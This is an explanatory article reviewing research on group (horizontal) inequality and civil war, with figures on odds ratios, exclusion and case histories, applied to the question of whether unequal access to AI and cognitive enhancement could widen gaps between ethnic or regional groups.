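# Could unequal access to AI and cognitive enhancement lead to civil conflict between groups?

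## What is group inequality, and how could AI or enhancement produce it?

Group inequality is a gap in wealth, power, social services or cultural standing between groups whose members share an identity, such as an ethnicity, a religion or a home region. Researchers who study civil war usually call it horizontal inequality and distinguish it from individual, or vertical, inequality, which is the gap between people or households regardless of group. Research on civil war links violence more closely to group inequality than to individual inequality.

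Some people get AI systems and technologies that raise mental abilities earlier than others, and in better versions. If the people who get them first belong mostly to one ethnic group or region, the technology could widen the kind of gap between groups that has preceded wars. Nobody has measured the whole path from unequal access to war. The concern is based on findings about ethnic groups since 1946 and expectations about technologies that are a few years old or do not exist yet.

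### The same incomes, sorted differently

Economists usually measure inequality between individuals with the Gini coefficient, a number that is 0 when everyone has the same income and approaches 1 when one person has all of it. The Gini doesn't depend on which group each person belongs to. Imagine a country of eight people, four Greens and four Blues, in which four people earn 10,000 a year and the other four earn 30,000. The Gini is 0.25 whether the higher earners are all Blues or two from each group.

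| Who earns what (thousands) | Greens | Blues | Gini | Average Blue income divided by average Green income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 10, 10, 30, 30 | 10, 10, 30, 30 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
| Partly sorted | 10, 10, 10, 30 | 10, 30, 30, 30 | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| Fully sorted | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 30, 30, 30, 30 | 0.25 | 3.0 |

In the evenly spread country, income and identity are cross-cutting divisions, because a poor Green has poor Blue neighbours and rich Green cousins. In the fully sorted country they are reinforcing divisions, because they divide people into the same two groups. A Green politician there can argue that Greens are poor because they are Green, and everyone's income is consistent with that claim.

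The ratio in the last column is the simplest measure of group inequality, and Stewart, Brown and Mancini (2010), in *Monitoring and measuring horizontal inequalities*, recommend it for comparing two groups. For countries with many groups, they prefer measures that weight each group by its population, such as a Gini computed on group averages, which would be 0 in the top row and 0.25 in the bottom one. In Indonesian data, they found only a low correlation between individual and group inequality, so the ordinary Gini is a poor measure of group inequality. Cederman, Weidmann and Gleditsch (2011), in *Horizontal Inequalities and Ethnonationalist Civil War*, think this is why influential studies that used the Gini found no link between inequality and civil war, while case studies repeatedly found one.

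### Four dimensions, and the groups that count

Frances Stewart, a development economist at Oxford, did much to establish the idea. Her 2008 definition, quoted by Cederman and colleagues, is "inequalities in economic, social or political dimensions or cultural status between culturally defined groups". Her earlier definition, in *Horizontal Inequalities* (2002), did not include cultural status.

The economic dimension covers income, jobs and assets. Which of these matter to people varies a good deal from place to place. Stewart and colleagues observe that people's actions in Zimbabwe suggest they care about land. The social dimension is access to services such as schools, health care and housing. In Sri Lanka, access to higher education is one of people's main concerns. Cultural status is the standing of a group's language, religion, holidays and customs. Several marginalised groups in Sudan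 took up Arabic over a few decades, partly because the regime pushed it and partly because people needed the dominant language to get ahead.

The political dimension of group inequality covers the presidency, the cabinet, the bureaucracy, the army and the police. Its most severe form is political exclusion, a group's lack of representation in the central executive. FEPS, a European policy foundation, gives the example of Ivory Coast. The north had long been poor, but President Félix Houphouët-Boigny gave northern politicians posts and tried to develop their region. After his death, the authorities barred the leading northerner, Alassane Ouattara, from standing for president and took the vote away from many northern citizens, and a violent rebellion followed.

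Ivory Coast also shows why researchers distinguish economic from political inequality. When a poor group's leaders sit in the cabinet, those leaders have a stake in the system. If they are excluded from government as well, they have a motive to rebel, and the group's members have reasons to follow them.

Stewart restricts the argument mainly to groups that people cannot easily join or leave, since someone who can switch groups has little reason to fight over the boundary between them. Even ethnic boundaries can change, though. In Guatemala, a person born indigenous can become Ladino, a member of the Spanish-speaking majority culture. Malaysia's Orang Asli formed a single indigenous group out of at least eighteen separate identities to mobilise first against the British and later for their rights in the independent state. Unequal treatment can itself strengthen group boundaries, because people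 who suffer discrimination together become more aware of what they share.

By this standard, "people who use AI" are not a group today. Anyone with a phone and an internet connection can start using AI in a minute, and hardly anyone would consider it part of their identity. The more plausible worry is that AI could make an existing group, such as the Greens, poorer or weaker relative to the Blues. A new identity based on the technology is conceivable, but it would have to form first.

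### What counts as a civil war

The most widely used figures on armed conflict come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP) in Sweden. It records an armed conflict when a government and an organised opponent fight over who governs or over territory, and the fighting kills at least 25 people in a calendar year. To qualify, a rebel organisation must have announced a name for itself. UCDP classifies the conflict as a war when battle deaths reach 1,000 in a year. The death count includes civilians who die in crossfire or bombardment.

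Researchers often call any conflict above the lower threshold a "civil war", so the term can cover a small insurgency that most people outside the country never hear of. Pettersson (2026) explains in *UCDP/PRIO Armed Conflict Dataset Codebook* that deaths are counted by calendar year, so thirty deaths between June and September make a conflict year, while thirty between November and February may not. A single attack can be enough to pass the threshold, as the Omagh bombing was in Northern Ireland in 1998. Other datasets set a higher threshold, such as the Correlates of War project, which starts at 1,000 deaths according to a comparison by Our World in Data. Most of the statistical work is aimed at predicting civil war onset, the first year in which fighting between a state and an organised rebel group passes whichever threshold the researchers have chosen.

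Such conflicts are common now. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) records 65 conflicts in 2025 with a state on at least one side, the most since the series began in 1946. Eight were between states and 57 were inside countries. Thirteen of the 65 reached the level of war.

Other kinds of unrest fall outside these numbers. ACLED, a project that logs political violence event by event, defines a protest as a public demonstration of three or more people who do not use violence. If they throw rocks or destroy property, the event is a riot. Neither category requires a death. Uppsala University's *New data on violent political protest in UCDP* (2022) introduced a category between riots and rebellion, for loosely organised civilians who challenge the state in violence that kills at least 25 people a year. START, which maintains the Global Terrorism Database, reports that its earlier data defined terrorism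 as the use or threat of illegal force by a non-state actor to pursue a goal "through fear, coercion, or intimidation". Because terrorism is defined by its method, rebels in a civil war can also be terrorists.

Civil war data exclude fighting between armed groups when neither is a government, which the UCDP classifies as non-state conflict. Two communities, one rich in AI and one without it, could therefore kill each other for years without appearing in the civil war data. Those data cover groups that take up arms against a state, often one controlled by another group. Stewart considers a much wider range of conflicts, attributing to group inequality everything from riots in Yorkshire towns to Biafra's attempt to secede from Nigeria. Evidence about one of these outcomes does not necessarily apply to the others.

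### Outside help, altered biology and implants

People can gain mental capacity from technology in ways that differ in cost, permanence and readiness.

AI systems help people without changing their brains. A person can ask a chatbot about a contract, or hand the whole negotiation to an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal on a user's behalf over many steps. Both are on sale. AI access means what a person can use of AI in practice. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) divides it into availability, quality and quantity. A shopkeeper with one free, mediocre agent and a firm that runs a thousand excellent ones both have access, but they differ in quality and quantity. For an agent to be available, it must be legally and commercially on offer, and the person must be able to use it. The paper also separates a foundation model, which is a general-purpose AI system, from a working agent, which needs additional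 software around the model. In October 2025 it described good software of that kind as still complex and supplied by only a few providers. Agents have since become ordinary commercial products, so the inequality probably depends more on quality and quantity now than it did then.

Cognitive enhancement usually means using drugs, devices or genetic interventions to raise the mental abilities of a healthy person or a future child. Modest forms of the drugs exist. Some healthy students and professionals take prescription stimulants such as methylphenidate, or the wakefulness drug modafinil, to concentrate for longer. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation can have several embryos tested and choose among them by genetic score. By 2025 a few companies had begun to sell scores for intelligence, though these predict it weakly. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins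 in 2018, but his aim was resistance to HIV, and editing embryos for intelligence remains hypothetical.

Brain-computer interfaces, which pass signals from the brain to a computer, are at an earlier stage as enhancements. Surgeons have implanted them in small numbers of paralysed patients, who use them to move a cursor or produce speech. These implants restore a lost ability, but an implant that makes a healthy person think better does not yet exist.

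At present, AI is the only one of these technologies with enough users and a large enough effect to change a whole group's position. Genetic enhancement would raise a different problem if it ever worked well, because people couldn't adopt it later in life the way they can subscribe to a better AI model.

### From access to war

*The Dynamics of Horizontal Inequalities* (Stewart, 2016) lists technological change, along with migration and climate change, among the forces that may reshape group inequality in future. An argument that technology could lead to civil war through group inequality has to establish five claims, any of which could be false.

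1. Access is unequal. This fails if free services come close to paid ones, or if prices fall so quickly that latecomers catch up before the delay has cost them much.

2. The inequality follows group lines. A gap between young and old, or between rich and poor inside every ethnic group, can be very large and still leave the country in the top row of the table above.

3. Unequal access changes income or power. People may use AI mainly for homework and entertainment, or it may help weaker workers more than strong ones. There is some early evidence for the claim: *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites several studies in which less capable AI agents predictably lost out when they negotiated with more capable ones. The paper leaves open whether this is worse than the inequalities people already live with, and expects agents to reduce at least one of those, the power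 of online platforms over their users.

4. People see the gap and resent it as a group. The name for such resentment is grievance, a perception, shared within a group, that it is treated unjustly. A family that pays slightly too much rent because the landlord had the better agent may never find out, let alone connect the loss with being Green. Stewart and colleagues suggest that concrete things such as jobs, housing and land may matter more politically than outcomes people do not see from day to day. They also warn that politicians and the media can distort what people believe about inequality. That cuts the other way, since a group could come to resent an AI gap that is small or imaginary.

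5. The grievance turns into organised violence. Most grievances do not. Rebellion also takes opportunity, meaning the conditions that make it feasible, such as money, recruits, terrain and a weak state, and people have less reason to try it where politics offers another way to get redress. Ghana had much the same economic gap between north and south as Ivory Coast. A comparison by Arnim Langer, which Stewart (2015), in *Horizontal inequalities*, summarises, puts Ghana's escape from a major civil war down largely to its habit of including northerners in government and respecting their cultures.

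The five claims in this argument are less likely to all hold than they seem when read one at a time. If each had a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance of all five holding would be about 17 per cent. The 70 per cent figure is invented, and for some countries it is surely far too high for the last claim.

Stewart points out that privileged groups start conflicts too, either because they fear demands from below or because they want to keep their wealth to themselves. This route differs from the chain, which follows the anger of the group left behind. Cederman and colleagues mention Slovenia and Croatia, the rich republics that broke away from Yugoslavia. A region that grew wealthy on AI and tired of subsidising the rest of its country would be in a similar position, and conflict could start even if the poorer groups felt no resentment.

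## How well does group inequality predict civil war?

Two of the most influential statistical studies of civil war found no sign that economic inequality makes it more likely. The studies, by the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin (2003) and the economists Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler (2004), compared countries using the Gini coefficient and allowed for other conditions. Collier and Hoeffler also found no sign of an effect from inequality in land ownership.

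They concluded that grievances do little to explain war. They argued that all societies may contain groups with exaggerated grievances, so grievances can't explain why only some societies have rebellions. Laitin similarly considered ethnic grievances common and mostly latent, and thought the causes worth studying are the ones that turn those grievances into violence.

This argument works if serious grievances are about equally common everywhere. The Gini can't show whether they are because it ignores groups, so Cederman and colleagues objected that the null results did not test the effect of group grievances. They also pointed out that data on income distribution were poor.

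Studies already disagreed about how inequality relates to conflict before the null results appeared. The political scientist Mark Lichbach surveyed 43 quantitative studies in 1989, as Selway (2017) describes in *Inequality and Identity-Based Conflict*. Some linked inequality to more conflict and some to less. Others found that conflict was highest at middling levels of inequality, that it was lowest there, or that the two were unrelated.

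In *Inequality, Culture, and Violence*, Hillesund and Østby (2026) review newer work with better data and find little evidence that inequality between individuals causes civil war. Such inequality is associated with riots, strikes, assassinations and guerrilla fighting, but most of those associations disappear once researchers account for social mobility. This suggests that unrest occurs where poor people also have little chance of moving up.

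### Settlement maps over wealth maps

Testing the objection required data on the average income of ethnic groups worldwide, which few countries publish. Household surveys cover mainly developing countries, and only some record ethnicity. In 2011 Cederman and colleagues used maps instead.

They started with the Ethnic Power Relations dataset, in which country experts had listed 733 politically relevant ethnic groups in 155 states. A group is politically relevant if at least one organisation promotes its interests in national politics, or if it suffers political discrimination. A companion dataset maps the area where each group lives. To measure wealth, they used the economist William Nordhaus's estimates of economic output in 1990 for each cell of a global grid. Each cell covers one degree of latitude by one degree of longitude, about 110 kilometres across at the equator.

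The researchers then laid each group's outline over the wealth map and added up the output of the cells inside it. Where the outline ran through a cell, they split the cell's output according to where people lived. They divided the total by the group's population to get its income per head, *g*, and compared this with *G*, the average for all groups in the country. In Yugoslavia, the method ranks the Slovenes and Croats high and the Albanians of Kosovo among the poorest.

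The study measured whether a particular group started a rebellion. It counted a rebellion when a rebel organisation fought the state at least partly in the group's name and a significant number of the group's members took part. It excluded groups that monopolised or dominated the government, since they already controlled the state they would be rebelling against.

Each observation is a group-year, meaning one group in one year. Between 1991 and 2005 there were 6,438 group-years and 52 onsets. The map method works badly for tiny groups, which may occupy only part of a single map cell, so the main models include only groups with at least 500,000 members. That leaves 3,967 group-years and 42 onsets, or about one onset for every 94 group-years.

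### What a gap does to the odds

The inequality score for each group is

[ln(*g*/*G*)]²

where ln is the natural logarithm. A group at the national average scores 0. The logarithm puts a group with twice the average income exactly as far from the average as a group with half of it, at +0.69 and −0.69. Squaring removes the sign, so both groups score 0.48, and it also gives large gaps much more weight than small ones.

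A regression model then estimates how the risk of an onset changes with this score, holding constant other conditions, including political exclusion, the group's size relative to the groups in power, national income and the number of years the group has been at peace. In Cederman and colleagues' Model 3, the coefficient on the score is 1.7342. The odds of an onset are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and the odds ratio is a group's odds divided by those of an otherwise similar group at the national average. This ratio equals *e* raised to the power of 1.7342 times the group's score.

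The table applies this to four gaps. Its last column uses the coefficient from a simpler model that includes the small groups, 0.6661.

| Group income relative to the national average | Score | Odds ratio, groups of 500,000 or more | Odds ratio, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times, or 0.83 times | 0.03 | 1.06 | 1.02 |
| 1.5 times, or 0.67 times | 0.16 | 1.33 | 1.12 |
| 2 times, or half | 0.48 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
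| 3 times, or a third | 1.21 | 8.1 | 2.2 |

In the main model, small income gaps barely change the odds of civil war. A group 20 per cent richer than average has odds about 6 per cent higher, while going from twice the average to three times multiplies the odds by 3.5. Most groups are close enough to the average that the gap has little effect. The mean inequality score in the data is 0.096, which corresponds to an income about 1.36 times the average or about 0.74 times it. The result therefore depends heavily on a minority of groups that are very far from the average, such as the Chechens in Russia.

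Even with an odds ratio of 8.1, war remains unlikely in any one year. Suppose, for illustration, that a group with average income has a 0.5 per cent chance of starting a rebellion in a given year. A similar group with a third of the average income would have a chance of about 3.9 per cent. The odds ratio is also imprecise, since the standard error that Cederman and colleagues report implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 4 to 15.

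The estimated risk rises little at small gaps partly because the formula squares the measure of inequality, and squaring a small number makes it smaller. In another model, the researchers let the risk rise with the plain ratio between the two incomes. In that model, a group 1.2 times poorer than the average has odds about 25 per cent higher than a group just below the average, and a group three times poorer has odds about 9.5 times as high. The two models roughly agree about large gaps but disagree about small ones, so the evidence that large gaps matter a lot is stronger than the evidence that small ones hardly matter.

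A bigger problem is that the estimated effect of a threefold gap falls from 8.1 to 2.2 when the small groups are included, as the last column of the table shows. Cederman and colleagues attribute the difference to bad measurement of small groups, which is plausible, because random errors in a measure tend to pull its estimated effect towards zero. But the coefficient falls just as far, to 0.6586, when they keep the size limit and extend the period back to 1946. They had to assume that the wealth pattern of 1990 already held in the 1950s, so measurement error may explain some of this drop too. The effect remains statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. Its size is much less certain, and 8.1 is near the top of the plausible range.

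### Rich groups and poor groups

Because of the squaring, the formula gives the same score to a group with half the average income and a group with double. Cederman and colleagues tested this symmetry by estimating separate effects for poorer and richer groups, and the coefficients were almost equal, at 1.13 and 1.09. When they fitted a curve without assuming its shape in advance, the risk rose as group income moved further from the average in either direction, but the error bands clearly excluded zero only for the poorer groups.

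The result for rich groups looks weaker in later work. Cederman, Weidmann and Bormann (2015), in *Triangulating horizontal inequality*, combined the Nordhaus grid with household surveys and satellite images of lights at night. The surveys can distinguish groups who live in the same places, and night lights are a rough guide to economic activity that doesn't depend on government statistics. Their data covered up to 6,699 group-years after the Cold War.

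The results differed a good deal when the researchers used each source separately. The Nordhaus grid showed a significant effect for poor groups but not for rich ones. Night lights showed no significant effect for either. Surveys, which covered fewer groups, showed a strong effect for poor groups and a slightly negative, insignificant one for rich groups. Both effects became significant only when the researchers combined sources. Their preferred mix gives each source more weight where it is likely to be accurate.

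They mixed the Nordhaus grid with night lights because the grid can miss differences between groups where official statistics are poor. In Myanmar, where those statistics are among the worst, the grid shows every group close to the national average, while the night lights show wide differences. A simple half-and-half mix of the two also gave significant effects, so the result doesn't depend on their particular weights, and it is less likely that they mixed data until something worked.

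The combined measure implies a smaller effect than the 2011 study did. Compared with a group at the average income, a group with half that income has about 1.5 times the odds of civil war, and a group with a third of it has about 2.4 times the odds. These figures are close to those in the lower column of the table.

The effect for rich groups rests on very few cases, some of them unusual. In one version of the analysis, it collapsed when the researchers removed a single group, the Bakongo of Angola. The Bakongo and the Ijaw of Nigeria have the highest wealth estimates of any groups that rebelled, but these estimates are based on light at night, which is inflated by gas flares in the oil regions where they live, and the people are far from wealthy. Cederman, Weidmann and Bormann also warn against generalizing from Slovenia and Croatia to rich groups as a whole. An earlier review, *Horizontal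 inequality and armed conflict* (Hillesund, Bahgat and colleagues, 2018), found solid support for the link between inequality and conflict among relatively deprived groups.

### Political exclusion

Exclusion from government has a separate effect. In the main 2011 model its coefficient is 1.168, which means that a group with nobody in the central executive has about 3.2 times the odds of rebelling of a similar group that shares power. An income about 2.3 times the average, or about 43% of it, would raise the odds by the same amount. A little over half of the group-years in the sample belong to excluded groups, so exclusion usually does not lead to war either.

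Cederman and colleagues also tested whether the economic gap mattered more for excluded groups than for included ones, and found no significant difference. If the gap has the same effect on both, the two odds ratios multiply, and the odds of civil war would be about 7.4 times as high for an excluded group with half the average income as for an included group with average income.

But with 42 onsets, a test could easily miss a real interaction. In their larger dataset, Cederman, Weidmann and Bormann found that economic inequality raised the risk mostly among excluded groups. Hillesund and Østby similarly concluded from the wider literature that political disadvantage amplifies the danger of economic disadvantage and may even activate it. That would fit the contrast between Ghana and Ivory Coast. It would also mean that a poor group with ministers in the cabinet has a lower risk of conflict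 than the multiplication suggests.

Groups that are economically disadvantaged but represented in government may still take part in other kinds of fighting. Hillesund and Østby report that these groups have a higher risk of communal violence, which the civil war data don't include.

Recent loss of power seems to raise the risk of rebellion more than exclusion itself. In the 2015 model that combines all three data sources, groups downgraded in the previous two years had about seven times the odds of rebelling, compared with about 2.3 times for excluded groups.

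### Tests by other methods

Household surveys provide a separate check on the link found in the map data. In *Polarization, Horizontal Inequalities and Violent Civil Conflict*, Østby (2008) used surveys covering 36 developing countries from 1986 to 2004. She measured economic inequality by household assets and social inequality by education, both between ethnic groups and between individuals. The outbreak of conflict was related to social inequality between groups but not to inequality between individuals. The evidence for economic inequality between groups was weaker, which fits less well with the map studies. Østby and two colleagues later studied regions in sub-Saharan Africa and found both economic and social effects.

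In 2012, Joshua Gubler and Joel Selway used surveys from about a hundred countries to measure how closely income differences followed ethnic lines. Civil war was more likely where income and ethnic divisions coincided, and this effect was stronger where the ethnic groups also lived in separate regions and had different religions.

In *Square Pegs in Round Holes*, Buhaug, Cederman and Gleditsch (2014) made the most direct comparison of group and individual inequality as predictors of civil war. Like Collier and Hoeffler, they compared countries, so they could test both measures in the same kind of model and include non-ethnic wars. Countries with a group much poorer than the national average had a significantly higher risk of civil war, as did countries where large groups faced political discrimination. Individual inequality, measured by the Gini coefficient, had little or no effect.

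They also tested how well the models forecast conflicts that had not been used to build them. This is a harder test, because a model can fit the past closely just by having enough variables. The group measures gave better forecasts than conventional models of civil war. This is the best evidence that group inequality predicts war in the ordinary sense of forecasting it, though a better forecast of a rare event can still be wrong about most individual cases.

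Other economists think inequality within ethnic groups matters more than inequality between them. Joan Esteban, Laura Mayoral and Debraj Ray argue that a rebellion needs rich members to pay for it and poor ones to fight, and that an unequal group has both. John Huber and Mayoral found support for this in a larger set of surveys, but Cederman, Weidmann and Bormann consider those findings inconclusive because the surveys differ so much from country to country. The two explanations are compatible. Patrick Kuhn and Nils Weidmann found that inequality within a group tends to drive conflict when there is also inequality between groups.

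### How much of this is settled?

Selway counted 51 quantitative studies of group inequality and conflict, 28 of them about civil war and similar large conflicts. Every study that compared the outbreak of these large conflicts across countries found that group inequality raised the risk. Yet he concludes that researchers can be certain only that economic and political inequality between ethnic groups, measured nationally, makes civil war more likely.

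Outside that area the results are patchy. Studies of ethnic riots contradict each other, sometimes within the same country. Findings on how deadly a war becomes are mixed. As of 2017, no study had examined whether group inequality predicts how long wars last, and none had measured cultural inequality. Selway also cites some evidence that making groups more equal can increase conflict.

Later reviewers are somewhat more confident. In *Horizontal inequalities, political violence, and nonviolent conflict mobilization*, Hillesund and Østby (2022) added 22 articles from 2017 to 2022 and called the evidence on violent conflict robust. They also found 20 articles on nonviolent action, such as demonstrations and strikes, but the results were inconsistent. In their 2026 review, they report that most newer studies of riots, terrorism and fighting between communities also find a positive relationship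 with group inequality.

Many of the fifty-odd studies share data and authors, so together they provide less evidence than the same number of independent studies would. According to the 2026 review, research on political inequality relies almost entirely on the Ethnic Power Relations datasets. If the experts who compiled these datasets were quicker to see exclusion in countries with a history of ethnic rebellion, the studies that use them would share that error. Most of the studies also have designs that cannot establish causation.

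### A dissenting result on inequality in general

In *Measuring Multidimensional Inequality and Its Impact on Civil War Outbreak*, Radatz and Baten (2025) reopened the question of whether inequality predicts civil war, which Collier and Hoeffler seemed to have settled. Radatz and Baten built an index of inequality within 193 countries from 1810 to 2010 and found that the risk of civil war rises consistently with inequality. They call the effect causal, based on a statistical technique intended to separate causation from correlation.

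The index gives equal weight to inequality in income, land ownership and height. Food and medical care affect how tall people grow, so if the poor are much shorter on average than the rich, living conditions are probably very unequal. Good records of height also exist for the early nineteenth century, when data on incomes are scarce. The study uses the Correlates of War threshold for civil war, which is 1,000 deaths in a year.

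This conflicts with the null results, which may be partly due to differences in data. Radatz and Baten cover more than a century that most other studies leave out, and they include land and health as well as income. Their index also does not separate inequality between groups from inequality within them. A country where one region or ethnic group is very poor will tend to score high, so group inequality could explain some of the effect. Before the American Civil War, for example, the height gap between unskilled workers and people with higher incomes grew from 1.6 to 3.0 centimetres over several decades, but the war was between regions divided over slavery, not between workers and the rich.

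The University of Tübingen's press release about the study, *Economic inequality increases risk of civil war*, quotes Baten as saying that the risk of civil war in the United States has risen from 10 to 21 per cent in thirty years. This is presumably the risk per decade, since the study counts civil wars by decade. That seems far too high, because the United States had one civil war in the twenty decades covered, and American income is now far above that of nearly every country where civil wars have recently begun.

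Radatz and Baten still give a reason not to dismiss individual inequality altogether. If they are right, AI could raise the risk of war by increasing inequality across a whole country, even if the gains were not divided along group lines. But most other studies since 2003 have found otherwise, and one new index is not enough to outweigh them.

### Stretching the result to new cases

The wealth data in the 2011 study come from Nordhaus's grid for a single year, 1990. The later versions available at the time only adjusted the grid for population. Cederman and colleagues defend using one year by pointing out that relative group wealth changes slowly, and the 2015 study notes that Kosovo's Albanians were at the bottom of the Yugoslav ranking in the 1950s and again in the 1970s. The defence is reasonable, but it means that the study compared groups with long-standing gaps rather than following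 groups as a gap opened. If a technology made one group much richer within ten years, people might react more strongly than they do to an old inequality, or hardly at all.

The map method also works only when groups live in different places. It can't measure the gap between Hutu and Tutsi in Rwanda, who were neighbours, and the 2011 study left out groups spread across a whole country. The surveys added in 2015 cover some of these groups, but not very accurately. In South Africa, the three sources still show a smaller income gap between racial groups than the census does.

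A possibly related limit is that Cederman and colleagues found that economic inequality affected only wars over territory, not wars over control of the government. They acknowledge that this could be a by-product of their method, which is based on geography. However, Buhaug and his co-authors found a similar split, in which economic inequality was associated mainly with separatism, and political discrimination with attempts to take over the central government. An AI gap between regions would therefore resemble the cases in this evidence more closely than an AI gap between religious groups who share the same cities.

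The main models also include only 42 war onsets. Of these, 24 were territorial, and six of the other 18 took place in Afghanistan. Only one of the 42, the Basque conflict in Spain in 1991, was in a rich democracy. Other things being equal, each doubling of national income cuts the odds of an onset by about 45 per cent, so a group in a country ten times richer than another has about a seventh of the odds. For most of the countries furthest ahead in AI, these data contain almost no wars to learn from.

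The results held up under many checks, including removing the very richest and poorest groups, subtracting oil income, and dropping groups that were already fighting in 1990, in case war had made them poor. The effect weakened without the extreme groups but remained significant. These checks don't address the small number of wars in the sample.

### Group inequality over time

Group inequality appears to have fallen for decades. *Inequality and Armed Conflict* (Bahgat, Dupuy and colleagues, 2017), a report from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, found that it had declined steadily around the world for 25 to 30 years and reached the lowest level on record. Economic inequality between individuals, however, was at an all-time high. The two can move in opposite directions, for example if some Greens become as rich as the richest Blues while most people in both groups stay poor.

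There is no equally broad measurement from the past few years. *On data and trends in horizontal inequality*, a working paper from UNU-WIDER, the United Nations University's economics institute, also found an overall decline in the developing world, with large differences between countries and between economic, social and political inequality. A UNU-WIDER policy brief reports that ethnic gaps in education have narrowed, but that the data on trends have notable weaknesses. The United Nations' *Reduced inequalities* gives recent evidence from 119 countries that points to rising discrimination. Discrimination can grow while income gaps shrink, so this is consistent with the earlier findings, but the decline may not have continued on every dimension.

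Inequality between groups appears to have fallen for decades, yet Uppsala's count of conflicts involving a state reached a record high in 2025. Changes in group inequality therefore can't be the main reason why the world has more or fewer wars at a given time. The studies mostly compare groups or countries with one another, and they are better at identifying which groups are more likely to rebel than at predicting when a rebellion will start.

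## Does group inequality cause the violence, and by what steps?

Group inequality could predict civil war without causing it. A remote, mountainous homeland might make a group both poor and hard to defeat, or an earlier war might have ruined its economy. Most statistical studies measure inequality and war but not the steps between them, so they can't easily rule out these explanations. Researchers have therefore tried to work out what those steps would be and to check whether they occurred in actual wars.

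### From a gap to a rebellion

Cederman and colleagues describe a sequence that starts with identity. Suppose the Greens are poorer than the Blues and have nobody in the cabinet. The gap has little effect until the Greens think of themselves as Greens. Ethnic identity matters much more to people in some places and decades than in others, but once it matters, people tend to compare their group with others. If the Greens decide that the Blues' position is unfair, they feel anger and resentment. Cederman and colleagues draw on the political scientist Roger Petersen, who describes resentment as what people feel when a group with no right to a superior position dominates them politically.

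The Greens also have to blame the state. Cederman, Gleditsch and Halvard Buhaug make this step explicit in their 2013 book, the fullest version of the grievance account. Politicians can encourage the blame. According to Stuart Kaufman, who studied the war in Moldova, rival leaders compete to make the most extreme demands, until a dispute over something like an official language looks like a fight for the group's survival.

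An angry group still has to recruit fighters. If it wins, every member benefits, including those who stayed at home, so each has a reason to let others fight. Cederman and colleagues think researchers have exaggerated this free-rider problem. In a war zone, staying at home may be no safer than joining the rebels. Members of an ethnic group often know who is shirking, and experiments show that people will punish free riders even when doing so leaves them worse off. A shared sense of injustice also makes recruiting easier, so Cederman and colleagues treat grievance as a resource for rebel organisers as well as a motive.

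The group then makes demands, perhaps for seats in government, regional autonomy or independence. If the government shares power, or convinces the Greens that it soon will, they have little reason to take up arms. If it refuses or attacks the protesters, more Greens may decide that only force will work. The 2013 book treats each of these steps as necessary, so its account can be tested. By this account, a war in which the excluded group never protested about its exclusion must have had some other cause.

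### Many grievances, few wars

The opposing account starts from how rare wars are. Even if excluded groups had started all 42 rebellions in the main 2011 sample, about 98 per cent of their group-years would have passed without one. A grievance that lasts for decades can't by itself explain why fighting begins in a particular year or country. David Snyder and Charles Tilly made a similar argument against earlier grievance theorists in 1972, and Collier and Hoeffler revived it thirty years later.

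On this view, opportunity explains why civil wars break out in some places and not others. Nearly all researchers agree that low national income, weak institutions and inaccessible territory make civil war more likely. Collier also distrusts what rebels say about their motives, because a leader who mainly wants diamonds or power has good reason to talk about justice.

Recent statistical evidence supports this view. De Soysa, Finseraas and Vadlamannati (2024), in *Group Grievances, Opportunity, and the Onset of Civil War*, found that from 1990 to 2017, political conditions likely to cause group grievances predicted civil war less well than economic freedom (market-friendly policies and private ownership) did. They suggest that when people can't trade freely, they build smuggling routes and shadow markets to evade the state, and rebels can later use the same routes to survive.

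But excluded groups have about three times the odds of rebelling, which they would not have if grievances were equally common and equally strong everywhere. Defenders of the opportunity account have to show that something else about those groups explains the difference. Cederman, Wimmer and Min (2010) also objected in *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* that other explanations leave out what states do. In a passage quoted by Good Authority, a political science site, they describe the state as an institution that particular ethnic groups capture to different degrees. A state like that can give people a reason to rebel, and its strength or weakness can also affect whether they try.

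The two accounts are compatible, because a rebellion may need both a motive and a chance. The disagreement still matters for AI. If every society already has more than enough grievances for a war, another about unequal access to AI would add very little risk, and it would be more useful to ask whether AI makes rebellion easier.

### Fifteen wars, in order of events

*Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* (Leipziger, Rørbæk and Skaaning 2025) checks the sequence in 15 cases. Each case is an ethnic group that had no share of central executive power and on whose behalf rebels fought a civil war. Each war broke out between 1991 and 2021 and killed at least 1,000 people over its course. The study leaves out four cases in which an older war had restarted, such as the Moro rebellion in the Philippines, because the earlier fighting could have shaped what followed.

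For each case, the researchers read histories, news reports and human rights reports to check for two things they expected to find before the war. The first was that members of the group, not just a few leaders, had made demands on the state that explicitly mentioned their exclusion. The second was that the government had consistently failed to meet those demands. Nine cases fitted this sequence, and in the other six the fighting came before the exclusion.

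| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| The group protested about exclusion, and the government rejected its demands and attacked the group indiscriminately | Armenians in Azerbaijan (1991), Indigenous groups in Nepal and Banyamulenge Tutsi in Zaire (both 1996), Kosovo's Albanians in Serbia-Montenegro (1998), Fur in Sudan (2003), Murle in South Sudan (2013) |
| The group protested about exclusion, and the government wavered between concessions and force | Abkhazians in Georgia (1992), Chechens in Russia (1994), Serbs in Bosnia (1992) |
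| Armed conflict led to the exclusion | Pashtuns, Tajiks and Uzbeks in Afghanistan, Lari/Bakongo in Congo-Brazzaville, Hutu in Rwanda, Sunni Arabs in Iraq |

### Repression without aim

In November 1995, the Nepali government sent police into Indigenous districts to eliminate left-wing radicals. During the campaign, which the government called Operation Romeo, police tortured, raped and killed people and made arrests at random. Many local people who had taken no part in politics turned to the Maoists, who launched their war the following year.

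In Kosovo, the process took much longer. The authorities killed at least 57 people in response to mass protests in 1981. Over the next eight years, they arrested or interrogated more than 500,000 Albanians, about half of the adult Albanian population. Several of the people they imprisoned later set up the Kosovo Liberation Army, which went to war in 1998. A researcher who looked only at the few years before the war would have missed much of this.

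When violence is indiscriminate, staying out of politics no longer keeps people safe. Some join the rebels for revenge and others for protection. In Azerbaijan, Armenians feared that the 1988 pogroms in the town of Sumgait might be the start of a new genocide. A rebel commander in Darfur, the Fur homeland, said that his people were fighting for their lives. By that stage, exclusion from the cabinet was probably no longer people's main concern.

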